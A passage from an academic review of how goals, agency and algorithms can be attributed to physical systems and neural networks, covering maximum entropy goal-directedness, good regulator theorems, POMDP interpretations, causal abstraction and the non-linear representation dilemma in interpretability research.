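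Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), returns to Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict it. For a single decision, it works as follows:

1. Choose a decision variable D, such as the direction a mouse takes, and a utility function U over some outcome, such as whether it gets the cheese.
2. For every level of success that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. These policies are the predictions we would make from the goal alone, for agents of different competence.
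3. Find the one that best predicts the actual behaviour, and take the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of a guess that treats all the options as equally likely.

In symbols, for actual behaviour π and candidate policies q from step 2,

MEG = max over q of the average, under π, of [log q(D) − log(1/number of options)],

where q(D) may depend on what the system observes before it decides.

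Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction from the goal gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, and its average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, which is one bit in Yudkowsky's units.

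Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour directed at something the system can't influence, so we can't credit a rooster that crows every morning with the goal of making the sun rise. Multiplying a utility function by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases. The two opposite accounts of Armstrong and Mindermann's driver have the same symmetry. A minus sign would tell us which goal an agent has only if we assume that agents do better than chance at what they want.

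They also address the triviality objection by defining utility over variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the state of the world afterwards. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as we would expect from Shah's construction. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

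Their experiments show that some of the problem remains even when actions are excluded. A simulated agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid from one top corner to the other, avoiding a cliff along the top edge while wind sometimes blows it upward. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each goal size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function found |
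|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal got easier, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function found by search stayed high. With one goal square, it was slightly lower than the score for the true reward, since the search doesn't always find the best function. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it had been optimized for. Choosing a utility function because it fits the agent's behavior is a mild form of the post-hoc target.

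The marble also scores well on MEG. The observed variable is the side on which the bottom of the bowl lies, the decision is whether the marble rolls left or right, and the outcome is whether it reaches the bottom. The marble always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat that chooses between "on" and "off" gets the same score if the outcome is only whether the room moves toward 20 degrees. These scores are high because MEG measures only how much better a goal predicts the decision than random guessing does. Yudkowsky wanted goals to be compared with the best description that leaves them out.

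Given a choice of variables, MacDermott and colleagues treat a high score as evidence about a policy's goals. But a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that merely fit the behaviour seen so far. They also think it may eventually be better to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network, as Filan had wanted, but in 2024 they considered the methods too immature.

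## Structural constraints on goals and agents, 2018 to 2026

Chalmers excluded the light switch and its paper strip by requiring each component of an automaton's state to have a distinct physical region inside the system. Kenton et al. and MacDermott et al. instead tested how systems behave, and their tests do not exclude the marble under at least some descriptions. Requiring the right internal structure might exclude more systems.

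### The parts of an optimizing system

A heated house suggests what those parts could be. The thermostat and its heater are the optimizer, the room's temperature is the regulated variable, and the weather is the disturbance. Chalmers's conditions were about computation, but they adapt easily:

1. Each part occupies its own region, so we can change one and leave the others alone.
2. The room's next temperature depends on the heater and the weather.
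3. The heater's next state depends on the room's temperature, through the thermostat.
4. These dependencies hold for every combination of states, including combinations that never occur in normal use. If someone forces the heater on in a hot room, the thermostat must still switch it off.

Without condition 1, an observer could let each clock reading stand for all three parts. One o'clock could mean "freezing outside, heater on, room cold", and two o'clock "freezing outside, heater on, room warm". The labels would describe a well-regulated house, for the same reason that a CSA without separate regions is only an FSA in another notation. Condition 1 excludes the clock because nobody can change its "weather" without also changing its "heater".

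The marble meets condition 1 too, although Nagel hoped that a similar independence condition would exclude it. The bowl, the marble and a puff of air are in different places, and we can change any of them separately. Condition 3 excludes a marble in a rigid bowl, because the bowl stays the same wherever the marble goes, but it doesn't exclude a marble on a trampoline, which sags as the marble moves. None of the conditions restricts the target, so an observer can still say that the house was optimizing for 20.3 degrees at 12:07.

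We also need a way to find the optimizer, and Flint doubted that we can generally separate it from the rest of the system. Dovetail, which also wrote *Defining optimization*, proposes a test in *Optimizer*. If two states of the whole system differ only in one region, and one leads to optimization while the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region is an optimizer. For example, a house with a working thermostat settles at 20 degrees, and an otherwise identical house with a cut thermostat wire does not, so the test identifies the thermostat as an optimizer.

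However, the test also picks out the heater, the walls and the fuel tank, and it counts Filan's liver as an optimizer of his bank balance. Flint remarks that a small change to a robot's memory could redirect it, which suggests a stricter test: a region passes if changing it gives the system a different target. The thermostat passes because turning its dial from 20 to 15 makes the room settle at 15. The walls fail because thickening them leaves the room at 20, and the liver fails because a different one wouldn't change Filan's financial goal. But the marble's bowl also passes, because moving the bowl moves the place where the marble stops.

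*Optimizer* raises another doubt about its own test. Changing any single part of a state might produce optimization while changing several parts together does not. For example, a heating system might run only when exactly one of two switches is up. When both switches are down, flipping either one starts the heating, but flipping both leaves the room cold. The test then attributes the optimization to each switch, although neither responds to temperature. *Optimizer* compares such cases to synergistic information, which several variables carry only jointly.

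### A table that always wins

More fundamentally, optimization may not require any particular inner structure, since we usually judge an optimizer by its results. Theories of computation, by contrast, are about what happens between input and output, which is why Putnam could object that functionalism reduced to behaviourism.

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever removes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. One machine divides the number of counters by four and removes the remainder. Another does no arithmetic and looks up its move in a table of 16 entries, such as "19 counters: remove three", which covers every position it can face when it moves first. Chalmers could distinguish the machines, because only the first has a part that holds a remainder. But both win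 every game whatever the opponent does, so both optimize by Flint's definition, and it would be odd to deny that the table does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give a more realistic example of this kind in *Agents and Devices*. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo includes a neural network that proposes moves. Without the program's search through future moves, the network only reacts to the current position, but it still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while describing it as wanting to win at Go takes only a few words.

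The best reason to care about inner structure is that we can use it to predict what a system will do in new cases. If the game starts with 25 counters, the dividing machine still wins, but the table has no entry for 25. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) describes this as the difference between knowing and memorizing. A system knows a domain if a description of fixed length covers more and more cases, and it memorizes if its description has to grow with the number of answers. Filan also wanted to recognize an optimizer from its algorithm before anyone ran it.

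A lookup table that covers a rich domain would be too large to build. In Choi's example, a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that reliably succeeds in such a domain must therefore contain something more compact than a table, though not necessarily a search procedure or a representation of its goal. A system's inner structure seems more useful as evidence about how it will behave in untested cases than as part of the definition of optimization.

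### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Another kind of constraint limits what a system's internal states could mean. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, introduced interpretation maps, which assign each state of a machine a belief about some outside world, in the form of a probability distribution over that world's hidden states. The map must be consistent, meaning that after each input the machine's next state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule gives. This resembles the second clause of the simple mapping account, which also requires the map and the physical transitions to agree. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) likewise calls the approach similar in spirit to earlier work on computation.

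Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo added goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It specifies how actions change the hidden state, what the agent observes, and how much reward each action earns in each state. We can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if the beliefs we assign to its states follow Bayes' rule and its output in every state is the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

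For example, suppose that some cheese stays in either the left or the right square. At every step, a mouse-like machine smells cheese from one side, which is the correct side with probability 0.8. The machine adds 1 to a count for each smell from the right and subtracts 1 for each smell from the left. We can interpret a count of k as odds of 4ᵏ to 1 that the cheese is on the right. A count of 0 then stands for a probability of 0.5, a count of 1 for 0.8, and a count of 2 for 0.94. By Bayes' rule, each smell from the right should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and adding 1 to the count does that. If the reward is 1 for every step spent in the square with the cheese, the machine acts optimally by going right when the count is positive and left otherwise.

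A counter that stopped at 2 would not meet Biehl and Virgo's definition, because another smell from the right should raise the probability from 0.94 to 0.98. They accept that the definition leaves out systems that only approximate Bayes' rule.

No interpretation map can make the light switch solve the cheese problem either. Suppose we interpret a press as a smell from the right, and the lamp as the choice of a side. A press closes open contacts, so the odds for "closed" must be four times the odds for "open". The next press opens them again, so the odds for "open" must also be four times the odds for "closed". Only odds of zero or infinity satisfy both requirements. The switch would be certain of the same side in both states and should always choose it, but the lamp changes with every press. Interpreting a press as a smell from the left doesn't help.

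An observer who may also choose the POMDP has much more freedom. Biehl and Virgo don't give the following construction, but it meets their definition for any machine whose current state and input determine its next state:

1. Let the hidden states be copies of the machine's own states, and let them change by the machine's own rule.
2. Interpret each machine state m as certainty that the hidden state is m. Both change in the same way after every input, so the belief always follows Bayes' rule.
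3. Set the reward to 1 for the action that the machine takes in that state, and to 0 for any other.

The machine then acts optimally, like the twitching robot in Shah's construction. Every such machine therefore solves some POMDP, but the light switch shows that a machine can fail to solve others.

Even if we keep the cheese and the counter, the goal isn't determined. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the machine's real surroundings don't restrict the interpretation. We could interpret the counter as believing that smells come from the wrong side 80 percent of the time and as wanting to avoid the cheese. A count of 1 then stands for a probability of 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, and going right is the best way to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann's driver had a similar pair of opposite interpretations.

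### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof covered only regulators that were not "unnecessarily complex", and researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that perform tasks without any apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The paper represents a belief as a set of possible environment states, without probabilities.

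Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its action. Its next state depends on x and on a sensor reading. An observer chooses a good set G of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set R, a non-empty set that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The interpretation then uses two maps:

- **The belief map ψ** assigns to each agent state x the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. It must be consistent. Start with the states in ψ(x), work out where the agent's action would take each of them, and discard the results that conflict with the sensor reading. All the remaining states must belong to the set that ψ assigns to the agent's next state.
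- **The normative map φ** assigns to each agent state x the set of environment states that satisfy the agent's goal. It doesn't have to satisfy any consistency condition.

An agent is a subjective good regulator if ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x and ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x, which means the agent always believes that its goal is satisfied. To prove the theorem, Virgo and colleagues let ψ(x) be the set of environment states that R pairs with x, and φ(x) the set that G pairs with x. The system never leaves R exactly when ψ is consistent, so the agent is a good regulator with R and G exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with ψ and φ.

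A thermostat is an example. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 21. We count any temperature from 19 to 25 degrees as good, a range Virgo and colleagues use as an example. Let "on" stand for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21, and "off" for the belief that it is at 21 or 22.

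| Heater now | Possible temperatures | Reading a minute later | Heater next | Possible temperatures then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 20, 21 | 21 | on | 20, 21 |
| on | 20, 21 | 22 | off | 21, 22 |
| off | 21, 22 | 21 | off | 21, 22 |
| off | 21, 22 | 20 | on | 20, 21 |

Every reading is among the possibilities in the last column, so the belief map is consistent. After a reading of 21, a perfect reasoner would know the room is at exactly 21, but the definition allows agents to forget.

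We can't assign beliefs to the thermostat arbitrarily. If "on" meant exactly 20 degrees and "off" meant exactly 22, then after a minute of heating from 20 the room would be at 21, but the thermostat, still on, would represent the belief that it was at 20. The goals are much less constrained. Instead of keeping the room between 19 and 25 degrees, we could assign the goal of keeping it above 10, or at any temperature except 30.

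An observer can also let G equal R. Suppose the heater breaks and the room cools to 5 degrees and stays there. If both sets contain only the combination "thermostat on, room at 5 degrees", the thermostat counts as a good regulator with the goal that the room be at 5 degrees and the correct belief that it is. The same method works for any system, because the observer can put into both sets every combined state that the system will pass through from now on. This is the post-hoc target again. It doesn't allow every goal, however, because with the real room as the model, no interpretation makes either thermostat keep the room at 25 degrees.

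Virgo and colleagues accept that an observer has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and the way it achieves that goal. A robot's goal might be its designer's specification, and an organism's might be a biologist's hypothesis about how it evolved. But they say the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

Virgo and colleagues also discuss trivial interpretations. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it can never change, and they doubt that we should take such a belief seriously. A detective who searches for clues and rules out suspects has beliefs that change with what he learns. They say that the detective is more "intertwined" with his environment, but they don't define the term precisely.

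An interpretation can be trivial even if the beliefs it assigns change over time. Two identical clocks set to the same time are an example. If R and G both contain every combination in which the clocks agree, each reading of one clock stands for a correct belief about the other, although neither clock affects the other. Requiring influence in both directions would exclude this case. Virgo and colleagues also suggest defining an organism's good set as the states in which it still exists. This would prevent an observer from choosing the goal after the fact, but it would also give a rock the goal of continuing to exist.

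### Agents relative to an observer

Orseau and colleagues define agency by comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for it. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then

probability of an agent = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

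Orseau and colleagues apply this informally to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. There is a strong case for describing AlphaGo's network as an agent. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The marble is probably on the borderline too, although it scored as well as a perfect mouse on MEG. The two counter-removing machines get the same score, because Orseau and colleagues look only at behaviour.

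The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The devices reacted to the cell in front and the last move. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
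| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon made an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the result depended on whether the agents could change goals. Agents with a single goal scored 92.1, worse than the devices' 64.5, but agents that could change goals scored 30.3, better than both.

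This method avoids post-hoc targets here because Orseau and colleagues listed the four goals in advance. They also consider allowing every goal that a program can specify, with less weight on longer programs. Almost everything may then look like an agent if every device can also be described as an agent and the method penalizes computing time for devices but not planning time for agents. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal's description twice. The proposal shows how much the classification can depend on the observer's starting assumptions, and they accept this dependence.

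Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs. In their view, each condition requires a further choice:

- **Boundary:** we can include all of a neural network in the agent, or only its last few layers.
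- **Source of action:** the answer depends on which causal variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- **Goal:** a thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" because it is broken can count as having 20 degrees as its goal, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule for responding to inputs looks adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change in the rule counts.

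Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that we have to make them. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we can convert speeds between two frames once we know their relative motion. Abel and colleagues give no such conversion rules for agency, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. They mention predictive power as a possible way to choose a frame. Orseau and colleagues show how this could work. Once an observer has fixed the possible goals and devices and their starting probabilities, the behaviour determines the answer.

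### Do independent outputs block Putnam's argument?

Choi claims to have a definition that is immune to triviality arguments. It measures a system's intelligence density, log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to distinct inputs and C is the length of the system's description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help shorten the description of the other.

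Choi says that if Putnam were right, every system would have infinite intelligence density. He replies that relabelling a wall's states can't create independent outputs, because each state of the wall determines the next. But Putnam argued that a rock implements every inputless automaton, not that it produces many independent outputs. Choi can therefore deny that the rock is intelligent, but it still implements those automata under the simple mapping account.

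His reason is also too broad, since each state of a computer running a multiplication program determines the next one too. Elsewhere, Choi acknowledges that successive outputs within one calculation depend on each other, and says that outputs for different inputs should be independent. To apply that standard to the wall, we have to ask how it responds to different inputs.

Relabelling can make those responses independent. Suppose someone taps a rock with 1,000 different strengths. Its vibrations are easy to predict from one another, so Choi would count almost no independent outputs. But an observer could label each vibration with a different random 100-digit number, and the labels would be independent. Choi could answer that the list of labels is part of the system's description. The list takes about 332,000 bits, which reduces the rock's intelligence density to at most 0.00003. This is a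 good answer, but like Millhouse's comparison of computational interpretations, it relies on the length of the map from vibrations to labels rather than on independence.

Even this answer doesn't deal with every triviality argument. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes arguments that a map can reproduce all of an automaton's counterfactual structure if we may group physical states freely. One example is Chalmers's device, which keeps a list of its inputs. Lists of unrelated inputs are independent of each other, and the recording mechanism stays the same size as the lists grow, so by Choi's definition the recorder knows its domain, although it only copies. Choi admits that a truly random source also meets his criterion, and relies on the correctness of the outputs to exclude it. But an observer can use a short program that tests for primes to interpret each list as the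 correct answer to a question about prime numbers. Counting the map's length doesn't exclude this interpretation, because the program is short. The system really does test for primes if it includes the map, but otherwise it only records its inputs. Choi includes everything that contributes to the output, so the answer depends on whether the output is the list or the observer's reading of it.

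## Matching any algorithm to any neural network, 2025 to 2026

Choi's recorder tests for primes only if we count the observer's interpretation as part of the system. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a neural network runs have a similar problem. They can read and change every number inside the network, but they still need a map from those numbers to the steps of an algorithm. A 2025 theorem shows that if they may use any invertible map, a network that solves a task implements practically every algorithm for that task.

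### Swapping one variable at a time

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition roughly as follows:

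τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The state map τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Without interventions, this is close to the simple mapping account. The interventions serve the same purpose as Chalmers's strong conditionals, because they put the network into states it would not otherwise reach.

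Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within one pair, same or different, is also the relation within the other. The answer is yes for AA BB and for AB CD, and no for AA BC. A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first pair match, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ in the same way for the second pair.
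3. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

To test whether a network follows this algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. She then performs an interchange intervention, copying whatever is supposed to hold B₁ from the source run into the base run and letting the base run continue. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the same intervention.

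In the strictest version of causal abstraction, each variable has its own group of neurons, much as each component of Chalmers's CSA has its own region. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds an optional group for neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. But trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds u = 2B₁ + B₂, another v = B₁ − 2B₂, and the rest of the network outputs yes when u + 3v = 0.

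| Run | u | v | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AA BC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source, AB CC | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with u from the source | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | no |
| Base with v from the source | 2 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | no |
| Base with B₁ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

If we copy B₁ in the algorithm, neither pair matches any longer, so the answer should change to yes. Copying either neuron doesn't produce this change. To produce it, we have to recode the activations u and v as B₁ = (2u + v)/5 and B₂ = (u − 2v)/5, copy B₁, and convert the result back into u and v. Such an invertible recoding is called an alignment map.

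This map is linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal the variables. Most researchers use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses them to look for the variables of an addition algorithm in the language model Llama. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

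### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the alignment map to be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps of values that inputs can produce, if five assumptions hold:

- We can list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with sentences.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
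- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has at least one neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in layers that respect the order of the steps, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it already gives the algorithm's answer to every input.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Take a layer with three neurons, and suppose we want the recoded activations to hold B₁, B₂ and one spare number:

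1. Give each pattern of activations that some input produces a new code of three numbers, chosen so that any one of the three identifies the pattern. Different inputs produce different patterns, so we can work out B₁ from the first number and B₂ from the second.
2. Copy the first number from a source run into a base run. No input produces this mixture, because its first number belongs to one pattern and the others belong to another. We are therefore still free to decide which activations it stands for.
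3. The mixture tells us which B₁ it contains and which base input the rest came from, so we can work out how the algorithm would answer. Find activations that no input produces and that make the rest of the network give this answer, and let the mixture stand for them.
4. Treat every other mixture in the same way. We never run out of activations, because we can list the mixtures one by one, whereas the activations that lead to any given answer form a continuum.

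In later layers, the spare number preserves a record of the earlier variables. In step 3, whoever builds the map does the algorithm's work, just as whoever built the map for Chalmers's prime tester did the division.

In Chalmers's ever-growing counterexample to his own definition, every part likewise recorded the whole. Here the network doesn't have to grow to do this, because a single number with unlimited digits can identify any of infinitely many inputs. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about idealized networks, since real activations have limited precision. An activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, far fewer than the number of possible sentences.

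The last assumption also limits the result. A network that translates French does not necessarily implement an algorithm for addition. The theorem is therefore closer to Putnam's second result, that any system with the right inputs and outputs realizes the automaton, than to his result about rocks. Putnam's construction covered only one run, but this one covers every input and swap, and it gives each variable a separate coordinate. Geiger and colleagues call it an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. That seems right, because the theorem satisfies versions of the conditions that philosophers had added to block Putnam. It also revives Putnam's charge of behaviourism, because two networks that always give the same answers implement the same algorithms, provided both are large enough and meet the other assumptions.

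### Perfect scores for untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity and measured their interchange-intervention accuracy on new examples. They used reversible neural networks for the non-linear maps, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

They began with the same-or-different task and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in an accessible form there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. So a researcher's conclusion about where the network makes its comparisons would depend on the kind of map she chose. The most complex map also reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained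 network with random weights.

Another algorithm for the task copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the activations still seemed to identify the first object.

They then tested language models on indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to", a model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Only those with 160 million or more parameters learned the task. But with random weights, models of every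 size reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy. The two smallest scored lower after training.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task in runs without a swap. In those runs, an alignment map followed by its inverse changes nothing, so an untrained model gives its own answer, which is usually wrong. After a swap between two different sentences, the map determines which activations the rest of the model receives, and these can lead to the right name. Sutter and colleagues calculate accuracy over swaps and report the model's unaided accuracy separately. Their score measures how well the map and the model do the task together, so an untrained model can score 100 percent even though the algorithm is not an abstraction of it under the theorem's definition.

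Training did allow the map to be simpler. The largest model began to master the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Linear maps roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only at the end.

This pattern suggests that we should prefer simple maps, as Millhouse proposed for computation in general. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the preference formally and that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They also see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Earlier researchers had the same dispute about probes, small classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

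Allowing only linear maps might also exclude genuine implementations. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence can store its symbols in a form that no linear map separates, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a large pretrained language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless defines a representation using linear maps of limited size. Any such restriction needs a justification, just as Godfrey-Smith's requirement of physical similarity did.

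### Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some recoding of the network from a chosen class. They are inclined to accept the definition even if that class has no limits. They hold that explaining something means being able to control it and to say what would happen if things were different. A map like the one in the theorem lets us do both for the algorithm's variables, because we can set each variable separately and get the predicted result.

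Geiger and colleagues test the definition on a circuit for the same-or-different task that seems to use the wrong method. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair match. Another, D₂, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. No other part uses D₁. If we define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ always shows whether the second pair match, and the recoded circuit follows the three-step algorithm. But setting B₁ to 0 now requires both fixing D₁ at 0 and rewiring D₂ so that it gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differ. Geiger and colleagues share the intuition that this circuit does not really run the algorithm, but they attribute it to our standards for good explanations rather than to the meaning of "implements".

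They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she fails, we attributed too general an ability to her. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a language model would handle variations of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

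The untrained language models fail this standard because the algorithm doesn't predict their output when nobody intervenes. For a model that can do the task, the outcome depends on how new the inputs are. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on sentences that were not in the training data, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only new names. Geiger and colleagues also report that such maps were strikingly difficult to learn. That matches the results for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not for the other algorithms, where the maps were nearly perfect.

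Like Schweizer, they accept many implementations and then ask which are worth citing. Their reply does as little as his to settle whether a machine is conscious, but it is much more satisfactory for researchers who want to predict what a network will do.

Geiger and colleagues also compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with results that infer an internal model from success, such as Conant and Ashby's. We could add the 2025 good regulator theorem to the list. People often present these results as showing that any system that behaves well enough must contain a certain structure. According to Geiger and colleagues, none of the results they discuss restricts the map needed to find the structure or shows how the agent represents anything. They suggest that we could read Sutter and colleagues' theorem just as positively, as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm. But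 the comparison also counts against the older results, because if we learn little from the fact that a network implements every algorithm for its task, we may learn equally little from the fact that a successful agent contains a model of its world.

### Misleading linear maps

A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for relying on linear maps by showing that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network so that they look like one variable. Its thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that handles English verbs correctly. The neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but its output doesn't feed into any other neuron.

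For example, let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n control the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. Now recode the two activations as z = g and w = n − g. A sentence about a man has z = −1 and w = 0. If we copy z = 1 into it from a sentence about a woman and convert back, we get n = w + g = 1, and the model writes "are". A sentence about a woman has w = −2, so copying z = −1 into it gives n = −3, and the model writes "is". Judged by these swaps, the model follows the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, even though it writes "is" when we leave a sentence about a woman alone.

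Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such a map for the rule about women and plural verbs in an ordinary Pythia model, without adding a neuron.

Their other main example is harder to dismiss because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, might add two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable. A slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions that seemed to contain it, and swapping their values changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared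 with 99.1 percent before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. About 45 percent of sums with random digits involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model depended on the two dimensions the map found. This is strong evidence that it doesn't, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Deleting the supposed variable tests whether the network needs it in normal operation, which swaps do not test. Chalmers's proposed causal relevance clause would exclude both the unread neuron and D₁ for the same reason.

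### Optimizers that search

Some definitions of optimization refer to algorithms directly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a set of options, such as possible actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This excludes Filan's bottle cap, which doesn't search for anything. It also seems to be the kind of definition Filan wanted, one that refers to a system's internal workings.

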